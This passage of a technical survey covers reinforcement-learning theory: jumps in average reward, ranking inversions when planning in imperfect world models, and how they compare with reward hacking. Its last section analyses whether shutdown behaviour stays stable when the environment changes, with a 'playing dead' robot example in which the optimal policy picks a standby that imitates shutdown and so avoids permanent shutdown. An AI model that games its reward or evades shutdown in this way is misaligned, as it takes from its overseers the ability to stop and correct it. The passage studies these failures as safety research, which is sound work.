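The long-run average can also be misleading over any period of practical interest. With ε at one in a billion, the well-paid post still averages about 0.9995 over its first million steps. Kearns and Singh give an example in which the rare event is good. A process earns nothing until, with a small probability Δ per step, it moves permanently to a high-reward state. The long-run average is high for any Δ above zero, but the process takes on the order of 1/Δ steps to get near that average. They therefore compare a learning agent only with policies whose average return settles within a given number of steps.

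### When the average is continuous

The jump disappears if the agent can recover. If a failed post recovers with probability q per step, the post works a fraction q/(q+ε) of the time, which approaches 1 as ε goes to zero. But if recovery is slow, the average falls steeply as ε rises. When a repair takes 1,000 steps on average, a failure rate of 0.001 halves the average.

Boone and Tuynman give a general bound of this kind. The change in a policy's average reward is at most the distance between the two MDPs multiplied by (1 + the span of the policy's bias). The bias of a state is how much more total reward the policy collects when it starts there than it would collect at its long-run average rate. The span is the difference between the largest and smallest bias. For the repairable post without failures, a policy that starts in the failed state loses 1 unit of reward per step for 1/q steps,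 so the span is 1/q.

This bound requires the policy to be *unichain*, meaning that the agent ends up circulating in the same set of states wherever it starts. A post with permanent failure doesn't satisfy this condition in training, because the agent stays in whichever state it starts in, working or failed.

For MDPs in which some policy leads from any state to any other, Boone and Tuynman also calculate a distance within which a unique optimal policy stays optimal, provided that no existing transition disappears. This serves the same purpose as the half-gap guarantee but without a discount factor, and it is just as conservative. With average reward, running the machine hard is optimal up to a breakdown rate of 0.25, but starting from p = 0.1, their formula guarantees that it stays optimal only for a rise of less than 0.007.

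Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, bounds the loss for a special class of problems. In the original environment, the next state depends only on the action, and the reward is the sum of one part for the state and one for the action, so the same action is best in every state. If the rewards and dynamics change by a small amount of order ε, an agent that keeps taking this action loses at most a constant times ε in average reward. Kantawala assumes that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a permanent failure.

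Shortest-path problems, in which the agent incurs a cost at each step until it reaches a goal, have no discount factor either. Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) prove a simulation lemma for these problems in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, but it applies only if the change in the dynamics is small compared with the ratio of the lowest cost per step to the policy's highest expected total cost.

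To see why some such condition is necessary, suppose each step costs 1 and the agent leaves a waiting room for the goal with probability 0.01 per step, so its expected cost is 100. If the probability falls by 0.005, the expected cost doubles. If it falls by 0.01, the agent never leaves and the cost is infinite. In a discounted problem, the cost could never exceed 1/(1−γ).

### Transitions that were impossible before

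The well-paid post's long-run average jumps because a failure that was impossible becomes possible. Raising ε from 0.001 to 0.002 doesn't change the average, which is 0 either way. In *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games*, Solan (2000) proves that the undiscounted value of a game between two opposed players is continuous where every transition has a positive probability. It can jump only where some transition has probability zero. The result covers MDPs, which are the one-player case of these games.

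A tiny change in the probability of a rare transition can greatly change the long-run average reward, even if the transition was always possible. Suppose that at each step an agent has a probability of 0.001 of moving permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step and a probability of 0.002 of moving permanently to one with no reward. Its expected long-run average is 1/3. Adding 0.001 to the probability of the good outcome raises the average to 1/2. If both probabilities were a thousand times smaller, adding 0.000001 would have the same effect, because only their ratio matters. According to *A Proof of the Vieille Result Using a Kind of Discount Factor* (2011), this sensitivity to absolute changes arises because the number of steps is unlimited.

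The effect of relative changes is easier to bound. If each of the two probabilities changes by at most 10% of its size, the average stays between 0.29 and 0.38. Kearns and Singh's proof uses the same idea when it turns absolute errors into relative ones. But this doesn't help with a new transition, since no percentage increase makes a zero probability positive.

Researchers therefore often assume that no new transitions appear. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) studies how to act well under the worst dynamics in a given set. For average rewards, its efficient algorithm with guaranteed precision requires that we know which states each action can lead to, so only the probabilities can be uncertain.

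*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes instead that every positive transition probability is at least some fixed minimum. A transition's probability then cannot shrink gradually to zero, so dynamics that are close enough allow the same transitions, and a policy's average reward varies continuously. With a minimum of 0.001, for example, ε is either zero or at least 0.001. The well-paid post's average reward is still 1 when ε is zero and 0 otherwise, but an arbitrarily small change in ε can no longer switch it between the two.

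*The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) argues for keeping the set of possible transitions fixed because transitions have a meaning in the application. Their exact probabilities may be adjustable, but adding new transitions changes the problem. This argument is good when the designer knows everything that can happen, but weaker when an agent moves from training to a new environment, which may contain a failure that the designer left out.

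Experience in training can't rule out such a failure completely. After n steps without one, an observer can be 95% confident only that ε is below about 3/n. The observer needs 26 steps without a failure at γ = 0.9, 296 at γ = 0.99 and 2,992 at γ = 0.999 to be 95% confident that the well-paid post is the better choice. For the long-run average, no number of steps is enough, because any positive ε makes the safe post better. Boone and Tuynman prove a similar condition for learning algorithms that must eventually find an optimal policy. Such an algorithm can stop and certify its choice at any desired confidence level only if some policy remains optimal in every MDP close enough to the true one.

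## Planning in a learned world model: when some ranking must be inverted

Many agents learn the dynamics of their environment from experience and plan in the resulting *world model*. Here the model corresponds to the old environment, P, and the real environment to the changed one, P′. A planner may choose a policy that does well in the model only because the model is wrong, which researchers call model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) defines exploitation by how the model ranks policies, and proves that an imperfect model almost always ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order.

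They compare two transition models with the same states, actions, rewards, discount factor and distribution of starting states. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π in each model. The pair is *exploitable* if some policies π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

Such a disagreement is an inversion. Two models are *equivalent* if they put all policies in the same order, including ties. A model is *trivial* if all policies have the same value in it. All three definitions depend on which policies one considers.

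The main theorem says that every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies, including those that choose actions at random, meets this condition, but a finite list of policies does not.

### A machine run hard some of the time

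Suppose the owner of the machine runs it hard with probability θ and gently otherwise. If repairs always succeed, the value from Working is

V(Working) = (0.8 + 0.2θ) / ((1−γ)(1 + γpθ))

This value rises with θ whenever γp is below 0.25. The value from Broken is γ times as large, so the starting state doesn't affect the ranking. All models with γp below 0.25 therefore give the same ranking of all stationary policies. For example, breakdown rates of 0.1 and 0.2 give the same ranking at γ = 0.9, although their Q*-values differ by up to 0.700.

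If γp is above 0.25, the value falls as θ rises, and the whole order reverses. Any two stationary policies therefore have opposite rankings in a model with p = 0.2 and an environment with p = 0.4. At exactly γp = 0.25, every policy has value 8, so the model is trivial.

The stationary policies for the machine depend on one number, so the order can only stay the same or reverse. There are more possibilities if the owner's policy can also depend on how much time has passed:

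| Policy, starting from Working | Value at p = 0.1 | Value at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle for 21 steps, then always hard | 8.1285 | 8.0519 |
| Hard for one step, then always gentle | 8.1280 | 8.0560 |
| Always hard | 9.1743 | 8.4746 |

The two models rank the first two policies in opposite orders, so the models are exploitable on this larger set. But the differences are tiny, and "always hard" is the best policy in both.

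### Why the inversion must exist

The proof starts from the fact that value is a rational function of the policy, a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The values of a policy are V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹r^π, and the entries of P^π and r^π are linear in the action probabilities. By Cramer's rule, each value is therefore a ratio of determinants, which are polynomials in those probabilities. The formula for the machine is a simple example.

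Now take a policy inside the open subset and let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of J₁ and J₂ there. Each gradient points in the direction in which changing the action probabilities raises value fastest. If both are nonzero and point in different directions, move the policy along

v = g₁/|g₁| − g₂/|g₂|

To first order, moving along v raises J₁ and lowers J₂. A small step along v and a small step in the opposite direction therefore give two policies whose order under one model is reversed under the other.

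This leaves the case where the gradients point in the same direction wherever both are nonzero in the open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the models must then be equivalent:

1. A rational function that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. The gradients are therefore parallel for every policy that gives each action a positive probability, not only for those in the open subset.
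2. For such policies, neither gradient is ever zero, because the model is non-trivial and there is a smooth one-to-one correspondence between policies and discounted visit counts. The factor relating the gradients varies continuously and cannot pass through zero, so it stays positive.
3. The policies with a given value of J₁ form a connected set. In terms of visit counts, they are a flat slice through a convex set. As one moves within this slice, J₂ doesn't change either, because its gradient is parallel to that of J₁.
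4. J₂ is therefore a function of J₁ alone, and it is increasing because the factor is positive. By continuity, the same holds for policies that give some actions zero probability.

So if two models give the same ranking of all policies within a small neighborhood of one policy, they must give the same ranking of all stationary policies. This is very demanding for most problems with several states.

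The theorem gives no information about which policies are inverted or by how much. Its proof constructs two policies that are arbitrarily close together and have nearly equal values within each model.

### Inversions with and without a loss

Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an environment of three states, 0, 1 and 2. Only state 0 gives a reward, of 1 per step. The discount factor is 0.9, and each state is equally likely at the start. Action a leads to state 0 with probability 0.7, 0.5 or 0.4, depending on the current state. Action b leads to state 0 with probability 0.1 from every state. In one comparison, the second model follows these dynamics 70% of the time and otherwise picks the next state uniformly at random.

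They label this pair equivalent, but their illustration covers only policies that choose a with the same probability in all three states. On the set of all stationary policies, the pair is exploitable:

| Policy | First model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| a in every state | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| b in state 1, a elsewhere | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| b in state 0 with probability 0.4, a otherwise | 4.42 | 4.10 |
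| b in every state | 1.23 | 1.86 |

The two middle policies swap places in the ranking between the two models. The mixed model is the first model with random restarts. Because restarts draw from the starting distribution, all stationary policies have the same ranking in the mixed model as in the first model with a discount factor of 0.63 instead of 0.9. The policy "a in every state" is optimal in both models, so a planner who optimizes in either one loses nothing when the policy is used in the other.

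Another of their pairs of models, which they found by searching through random transition matrices, has an inversion in which both differences in value reach 4.35. In the first model, all policies are worth between 1.23 and 5.70, so two policies can differ by at most 4.47. One of the two inverted policies must therefore be within 0.12 of the first model's best. In the second model, that policy is worth about 4.35 less than the other.

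A loss can also occur without any inversion. In another example, both actions have identical effects in the second model. This makes the model trivial, with all policies equally good, so no pair of policies is inverted. A planner using this model might choose b in every state and earn 1.23 in the first environment instead of 5.70. The environment and the model are still an unexploitable pair under the definition.

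### Restricting the set of policies

Inversions remain even if we consider only good policies. For any ε above zero, the set of policies within ε of the best contains an open subset, so the theorem still applies. If "best" means best in the model, the inverted policies differ in value by at most ε in the model, but the theorem does not limit how much they differ in reality. The theorem also applies to nearly deterministic policies, which choose one action in each state with probability at least some fixed number below 1.

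A finite set, such as the set of all deterministic policies, may contain no inversion. For example, the machine's two deterministic policies have the same order in any two models with γp below 0.25. In general, Bhamidipaty and colleagues know of no simple necessary and sufficient condition for a pair of models to be unexploitable on a finite set. They doubt that one exists, and suggest starting with special cases. For a short list of policies, one can evaluate each policy in both models.

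### The comparison with reward hacking

The definition of exploitation follows the definition of hackability in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which covers agents that maximize an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. With the dynamics fixed, the stand-in and the true reward are a *hackable* pair if some policy is better than another under the stand-in but worse under the true reward.

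Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. If the stand-in reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses a true preference, though it creates some ties. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the true preference.

Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for rewards, which states that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of reward functions is hackable on a policy set containing an open subset. Their proof relies on expected reward being linear in discounted visit counts, so two reward functions in the same environment are two linear functions of the same visit counts. This argument fails for two transition models because the same policy has different visit counts in each. The proof through gradients covers both cases because it requires only that each value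 function come from some MDP.

Their simpler argument for non-stationary policies does carry over. If two non-trivial models have no inversions between them, some policy is best in both and another is worst in both. An agent can toss a biased coin at the start to decide which of these two to follow, and the value of this mixture is linear in the coin's bias. For any other policy π, each model has one such mixture with the same value as π. If the two models' mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π in one model and worse in the other, which is an inversion. So without inversions, the two mixtures are the same for every π, which makes the models equivalent.

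The analogy does not hold for finite policy sets. Skalse and colleagues show that, for a finite set of policies and a reward function, there is always a second, non-trivial reward function that is not equivalent to the first but is unhackable with respect to it. They gradually change the first reward function until two policies it ranked strictly become tied, just before their order would reverse. The ranking has then changed, but no pair is inverted. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, since otherwise all the differences in value reach zero at once.

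Changing the dynamics may never produce such a tie. Suppose an environment has two states, each equally likely at the start, and each state has one correct action with reward 1 and one wrong action with reward 0. One policy chooses correctly in both states, a second only in the first state, and a third in neither. Under any dynamics, the first policy's return is 1/(1−γ), the third's is 0, and the second's is strictly in between. The ranking is therefore the same under every transition model, so a planner restricted to these three policies will rank them correctly even if its learned dynamics are wrong. But the example also rules out a general counterpart to the result for rewards.

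They also prove that for every exploitable pair of models, some reward function forms a hackable pair with the original one in the first environment. This links exploitability to hackability only weakly. The construction rewards the state-action pairs that π′ visits more often than π does, and it works for any two policies with different values, whether or not a second model ranks them differently.

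Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice. For example, it does little harm if a complicated policy has low value under the stand-in but is good in reality, because an optimizer is unlikely to find that policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for a stand-in reward earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. The same test can be applied to a model of the dynamics. If the owner currently runs the machine gently and plans with a breakdown rate of p = 0.1, the plan is to run it hard, which is worse than the current policy if the true rate is 0.4 but better if it is 0.2.

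### The safe horizon

Since inversions are so common, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when they must be small. They call a pair of models ε-exploitable if some two policies differ by more than ε in both models, in opposite directions. Suppose π and π′ are such policies. Adding the two differences and rearranging gives

[J₁(π) − J₂(π)] + [J₂(π′) − J₁(π′)] > 2ε

Each bracket compares one policy in two models, so the tight simulation lemma applies. Write h = 1/(1−γ) for the effective horizon and let δ be the largest total variation distance for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tight bound from the previous section becomes

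B = δh(h−1) / (1 + δ(h−1))

Each bracket is at most B, so B must exceed ε. Conversely, if B is at most ε, the pair is not ε-exploitable. Setting B = ε gives the quadratic equation

h² − (1+ε)h + ε − ε/δ = 0

Its positive root is the *safe horizon*:

H(ε,δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.909. If the effective horizon is no longer than this, two policies cannot differ by more than 1 in opposite directions in the model and the real environment. The formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ when ε = 1, so multiplying the horizon by ten requires a model about a hundred times more accurate.

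A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because total rewards grow too. Suppose instead that the tolerance is a fraction f of the maximum value h. The condition B ≤ fh then becomes

h ≤ 1 + f / ((1−f)δ)

For f = 0.1, this allows 12 steps when δ = 0.01. When δ = 0.0001, it allows 1,112 steps, compared with 101 for a fixed tolerance of 1. For f = 0.5, the limit is 1 + 1/δ, the same as the threshold for the well-paid post.

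No longer horizon is safe for all problems. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until a permanent failure and can choose between two actions. In the model, the first action is safe and the second fails with probability δ. In reality, the second is safe and the first fails with probability δ. At δ = 0.01 and h = 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the other is worth 10, so the inversion is exactly 1 in both directions.

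For other pairs, the bound may be far from the actual inversion. Doubling the machine's breakdown rate from 0.1 to 0.2 gives B = 4.74 at γ = 0.9, but does not invert the ranking of any two stationary policies. For the pair found by random search, δ is 0.64 and B is 8.52, about twice the actual inversion of 4.35.

A planner may also lose more than the tolerance ε by choosing a policy that is only slightly better in the model. Lobel and Parr's bound, which is twice the error in value, limits the loss to 2ε within the safe horizon. Suppose that both actions fail with probability 0.01 in the model, while in reality one never fails and the other fails with probability 0.02. The model is trivial, so no ranking is inverted, but at h = 11 a planner that picks the wrong action loses 1.83.

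### Planning less far ahead

The safe horizon shrinks as the model gets worse. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, reached a related conclusion about the discount factor. The agent is always scored with the task's discount factor, but planning with a lower one can improve that score if the model comes from limited data.

They explain this as a form of overfitting. They consider the set of all policies that would be optimal under some dynamics, given the known rewards. At a planning discount factor of zero, the set contains only the policy that maximizes immediate reward, assuming no ties. As the discount factor rises, the set gains policies and never loses any. For the machine, it contains only "always hard" for discount factors below 0.2 and both deterministic policies above that. A planner with a low discount factor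 has fewer policies to choose from, so errors in the data are less likely to lead it to a bad one.

The proof that policies never leave the set relies on slowing the environment down. If a policy is optimal for γ = 0.5 under some dynamics, it is also optimal for γ = 0.9 when the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9 at each step and otherwise moves as before. This is because every policy's value in the slowed environment at γ = 0.9 is exactly five times its value in the original environment at γ = 0.5.

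Their bound on the loss has two parts. Let h be the planner's effective horizon and H the task's, with rewards between 0 and 1. The first part, H − h, covers the later rewards that the planner neglects. The second is

2h² √(ln(2SAN/η) / 2n)

for S states, A actions, N policies that could be optimal and n samples of each state-action pair, where η is the probability that the bound fails. A longer planning horizon reduces the first part and increases the second, and more data favors a longer horizon.

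Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a task discount factor of 0.99. They estimated models from between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps and planned with several discount factors. The best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data in almost all the MDPs. The bound correctly predicts this rise but is too pessimistic to be used to choose the discount factor. Fifty trajectories provide about 25 samples per state-action pair, and at 95% confidence the bound is then smallest at a planning discount factor of zero. Choosing the discount factor by cross-validation, which tests each plan in a model built from held-out data, came close to the best fixed choice at every sample size.

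Bhamidipaty and colleagues see their result as corroborating this one, but the two answer different questions. The safe horizon assumes that the task and the planner have the same discount factor, so it leaves out the reward an agent loses by planning 11 steps ahead in a task that lasts 1,000.

Whether a shorter plan helps also depends on the model's error. Suppose the effective horizon is 1,000 steps in the previous section's example of two posts. If the model wrongly includes a 1% failure rate for the well-paid post, a planner using the full horizon chooses the safe post and loses 500, while one using a horizon below 101 steps chooses the well-paid post and loses nothing. If the failure is real but the model omits it, the well-paid post looks best at every horizon, so the agent loses 409 however short its plan.

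According to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), lowering the discount factor is not feasible for long tasks with sparse rewards, such as reaching a distant goal. Many planners instead look a few steps ahead, take one action, observe the real result and plan again. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning depth of trained agents and found that looking further ahead did not always increase the return, because prediction errors accumulated. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a jointed arm, and attributed this to short plans and replanning at every step.

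### Staying close to a known policy

Another precaution is to limit how far the new policy can move from the one that collected the data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the old policy almost never takes the action that leads to a certain region. Errors there barely affect the model's average accuracy because the data contain so few visits. In part of the region, the model predicts a reward of 20 when the true reward is negative, so the best policy in the model goes straight there.

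Their method allows each update to multiply the probability of an action only by a factor between 2−C and C, where C lies between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action the agent took 1% of the time can rise to at most 1.2% after one update. They prove that if the model's prediction losses are small under the old policy, a policy improvement in the model carries over to the environment up to a controlled error. On a standard set of Atari games, the algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods.

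The inversion theorem still applies because the allowed policies contain an open subset. The restriction limits the damage an inversion can do but doesn't remove inversions.

### Accurate values and accurate rankings

Developers often judge a world model by how well it predicts the next observation. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained models on one planning task, and the model with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst at long-horizon planning. The models also differed in how many past observations they used, so prediction accuracy may not explain the difference in planning.

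Robotics researchers also use world models to compare finished policies without running them on a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes agreement with the real ranking of policies a central goal. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested eight versions of a robot policy in a video model. The predicted success rates were too low but correlated strongly with the real ones. The paper's ranking measure weights each inverted pair by the difference in the two policies' real performance, so swapping two nearly equal policies has little effect on it.

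*PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states in a standard simulator and in two world models. The paper's own world model ranked all eight in the same order as the simulator, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. This is consistent with the theorem, since eight policies are a finite set.

The comparison model's estimates were off by 8.3 points on average, and its errors were largest for the best policies. The three strongest policies succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of trials in the simulator, but in only 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% in this model, which therefore ranked the best policy last of the three. A developer using the model to choose among them would pick the policy that succeeds in 82% of simulator trials. That policy's success rate is only 3 points below the best one's, even though the model underestimated the best policy by 18.3 points.

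## An agent that shuts itself down, moved to a similar environment

A change in the environment can matter even if it doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Suppose an agent reliably shuts itself down in testing once it has finished its task. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether it would still do so in a similar environment. They study shutdown because an agent that seeks almost any form of power has a reason to avoid being shut down, and because people who can turn an agent off can limit other harm it does.

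They represent shutdown by a set of safe states, and once the agent enters this set, it cannot leave. The designer chooses which states are in the set, and might include one in which the agent has handed control to people but leave out one in which the agent turned itself off after starting a copy of itself.

An environment counts as safe if every near-optimal policy reaches a safe state within a limited expected number of steps. The definition covers all near-optimal policies because an agent may keep learning after its developers have analyzed it. The rewards must favor stopping, for example by being negative until shutdown and zero afterward.

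### A distance between environments

The new environment may have different states from the old one. For instance, one state might have split into two. Transition probabilities then can't be compared entry by entry, so Gunter and colleagues compare states by the rewards they give and the states they lead to.

Two states are *bisimilar* if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. In the earlier machine with an indicator lamp, Working with a green lamp and Working with a red one are bisimilar. But exact bisimilarity is fragile, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2005), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, point out, because a tiny change in one probability can destroy it. They use a distance instead. For states s and s′ in two environments with the same actions and discount factor, one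 version of it is

d(s,s′) = max over a of [(1−γ) · |r(s,a) − r′(s′,a)| + γ · W(P(·|s,a), P′(·|s′,a))]

Here W is the Kantorovich distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability between states. Moving an amount q from state x to state y takes q · d(x,y) work.

This definition is circular, like that of Q*, and a contraction again resolves the circularity. If any two tables of distances differ by at most k in every entry, the lowest transport costs under them also differ by at most k, so applying the right-hand side to both tables gives results that differ by at most γk. By Banach's theorem, exactly one table satisfies the equation.

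The optimal values of two states differ by at most d/(1−γ). The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either environment to the closest state in the other. Changing the lamp from green to red gives a distance of zero, although the total variation distance was 1.

To be useful, such distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two environments is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Gunter and colleagues' proof of this is circular because it assumes the inequality at one step. In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) prove the inequality by induction for a closely related distance.

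### The stability theorem

Suppose that in an environment M, every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N expected steps from any starting state. Gunter and colleagues prove that there is then a positive number δ, depending on M, such that if an environment M′ is less than δ away from M and the safe states of M′ are *isolated*, every policy within ε/2 of optimal in M′ reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 expected steps. The safe states of M′ are isolated if every unsafe state in M′ is more than √δ away from every safe one.

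The proof first merges the bisimilar states of M, which does not change the longest expected time to shutdown. If δ is small enough, each state of M′ is close to exactly one merged state. Several states of M′ may be close to the same merged state, and the isolation condition ensures that they are either all safe or all unsafe.

Different groups of states are more than √δ apart, so carrying probability q from one group to another adds at least q√δ to the transport cost. The total transport cost is at most about δ, so q is at most about √δ. The probabilities of moving between groups are therefore nearly the same in both environments.

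The optimal values are also close, so a policy within ε/2 of optimal in M′ corresponds to one within ε of optimal in M, which takes at most N expected steps. This expected time varies continuously with the transition probabilities as long as it is finite, so it rises by at most one step for a small enough δ. The same argument works with any positive margins in place of ε/2 and one step.

Gunter and colleagues give no formula for δ, and they warn that it may be extremely small. For example, if a policy shuts down with probability 0.01 at each step, then N = 100. This probability can fall by at most 0.0001 if the expected time to shutdown is to stay at or below 101 steps. The proof bounds changes in probability only by about √δ, so δ would have to be about one in a hundred million.

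The theorem also requires the safe states in the two environments to correspond. The proof assumes this, but the statement leaves it out. Without this assumption, one could label every state of M′ unsafe, and the isolation condition would hold because there would be no safe states to isolate.

### Playing dead

The isolation condition rules out what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead", in which an agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but can still leave it.

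Suppose a delivery robot holds one parcel. At each step it can wait, for no reward, or hand over the parcel for a reward of 1 and turn itself off with switch A or switch B. In the original environment, both switches cut the power permanently. With γ = 0.9, the best policy hands over the parcel immediately and has a value of 1. Any policy with a value within 0.1 of this hands over the parcel with probability above 0.47 at each step, so it takes fewer than 2.2 steps on average. The environment is therefore safe with ε = 0.1 and N = 3.

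In the new environment, switch B only puts the robot on standby. At each step on standby, the robot wakes with probability 0.001 and finds a new parcel to deliver. Switch A still cuts the power. Writing v for the robot's optimal value when active and u for its value on standby,

v = 1 + 0.9u and u = 0.9 × (0.999u + 0.001v)

This gives v = 1.0081 and u = 0.0090. Switch B is now slightly better than switch A, so the optimal policy uses B every time and never shuts the robot down permanently.

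| Chance of waking per step | Optimal value when active | Distance from the original | Chance of permanent shutdown under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 1.0000 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.0803 | 0.0089 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.0081 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0008 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The distance between the environments is the distance from Standby to its closest counterpart, Off. With a waking chance of 0.001, this is 0.1 × 0.0090 = 0.0009. The theorem requires δ to be larger than 0.0009, so Standby would have to be more than √0.0009 = 0.03 away from Off in the new environment, but it is only 0.0009 away. Making the robot wake less often does not help, because the distance between Standby and Off always equals the distance between the environments, and a positive number below 1 is smaller than its square root.

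In Gunter and colleagues' own counterexample, every transition that used to lead to the safe state leads to the imitation instead. No policy can reach the safe state, so the failure does not depend on what the agent prefers. The robot, by contrast, can still choose a real shutdown, but the optimal policy avoids it.

### Why the reward hardly changes

The two switches are equally good in the original environment. In the new one, a robot that keeps using switch A still shuts down but loses 0.0081 relative to the optimum. Using switch B remains optimal but is unsafe, because the robot never shuts down permanently.

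The difference in reward is small because the robot stays on standby for 1,000 steps on average, and at γ = 0.9 rewards that far away have almost no weight. At γ = 0.999, the same chance of waking would roughly double the robot's value, from 1 to 1.997. Like a low discount factor, a test of limited length could hide the effect of waking, because the probability that the robot has never woken is still 90% a hundred steps after it presses switch B. But whether it ever wakes depends on an unlimited number of steps, as did the long-run average reward that jumped when a permanent failure became possible.

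Guarantees about reward therefore still hold when the robot plays dead. Tao and colleagues bound the loss from moving an optimal policy to a new environment by 2/(1−γ) times the largest distance from a state in the new environment to its counterpart in the original. They measure distance in units of value, without the factor of 1−γ, so the bound for the robot is 20 × 0.0090 = 0.18. The bound applies to both switches, but it doesn't show which one leads to shutdown.

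Checking the ranking of actions would not reveal the problem either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) notes that an optimal agent resists shutdown whenever staying on has a higher Q*-value than turning off. The robot prefers pressing a switch to waiting by about 0.1 in both environments, even though one of the switches does something different in the new environment.

The same discontinuity appears in research on checking probabilistic systems. In *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) compare a coin that always lands heads with one that has a tiny chance of landing tails and is tossed until it does. They use an undiscounted distance, defined as the lowest probability, over all ways of running two systems side by side, that the systems ever show different labels. The distance between the two coins is 1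 for any nonzero chance of tails, however small, but drops to 0 when tails is impossible.

In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026), Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if the systems can be run side by side so that both are certain to reach the same state. For example, two fair coins that both stop at the same "tails" state meet this condition. Off and a standby state with no chance of waking do not, because a system can't leave either one to reach the other. The paper proves that bisimilar states meet the condition exactly when small changes in the transition probabilities cannot make their bisimilarity distance jump. It also gives a polynomial-time test of the condition for any pair of states.

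In one model of a communication protocol, merging all bisimilar states reduces 5,192 states to 16, while merging only the robustly bisimilar ones leaves 2,765. The test for robust bisimilarity also applies to an environment once the agent's policy is fixed. If the developer labels the safe states, the test could show which apparent shutdowns depend on a transition probability being exactly zero.

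*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction in its guarantees for shields, which stop an agent from taking actions that might violate a safety requirement. When a shield is built from a learned model, the bound on undiscounted reward requires the model to preserve the graph of possible transitions, but the bound on discounted reward does not.

### Fixed policies and language models

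Gunter and colleagues' second theorem keeps the policy fixed, but the policy need not be near-optimal and no reward function is required. Their main example is a language model. Each state contains an embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the model's current input, and facts about the world that the model has no access to. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can produce. Safety is now the probability of eventually reaching a safe state from a given distribution of starting states.

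The theorem assumes a finite number of states and a policy whose action probabilities change at a limited rate, at most b, as an embedding moves. The size of a change in the environment is

½ · (number of states) · b · (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in the transition probabilities)

A small change of this kind can greatly increase the probability that the agent ever shuts down, but can only slightly decrease it. For any fixed k, the probability of shutdown within k steps varies continuously. If an agent has a 0.99 probability of shutting down within 10,000 steps, that probability stays above 0.98 after a small enough change, and the probability of ever shutting down is at least as high. The increase can be large because an agent that would otherwise run forever is certain to stop once every step has some chance of shutdown, however small.

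Playing dead is consistent with this result because the second theorem measures change differently. Sending the robot to Standby instead of Off moves a probability of 1 from one state to another. This adds 2 to the total change in the transition probabilities, the most a single state-action pair can add.

For small enough changes, Gunter and colleagues also bound how fast safety can fall. The decrease is at most the size of the change multiplied by

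1/(1−λ) · (1 + 1/(1−λ)) · (number of safe states)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the unsafe states from which shutdown is possible. A value close to 1 means that the agent may take a long time to leave these states.

Suppose an agent shuts down with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise continues, so λ = 0.99. After a change, each step also has a 0.0001 chance of moving the agent to a state from which it can never shut down. The probability of eventual shutdown falls from 1 to 0.9901. The size of the change is 0.0002 and the multiplier is 10,100, so the bound allows a fall of 2.02, although a probability can fall by at most 1.

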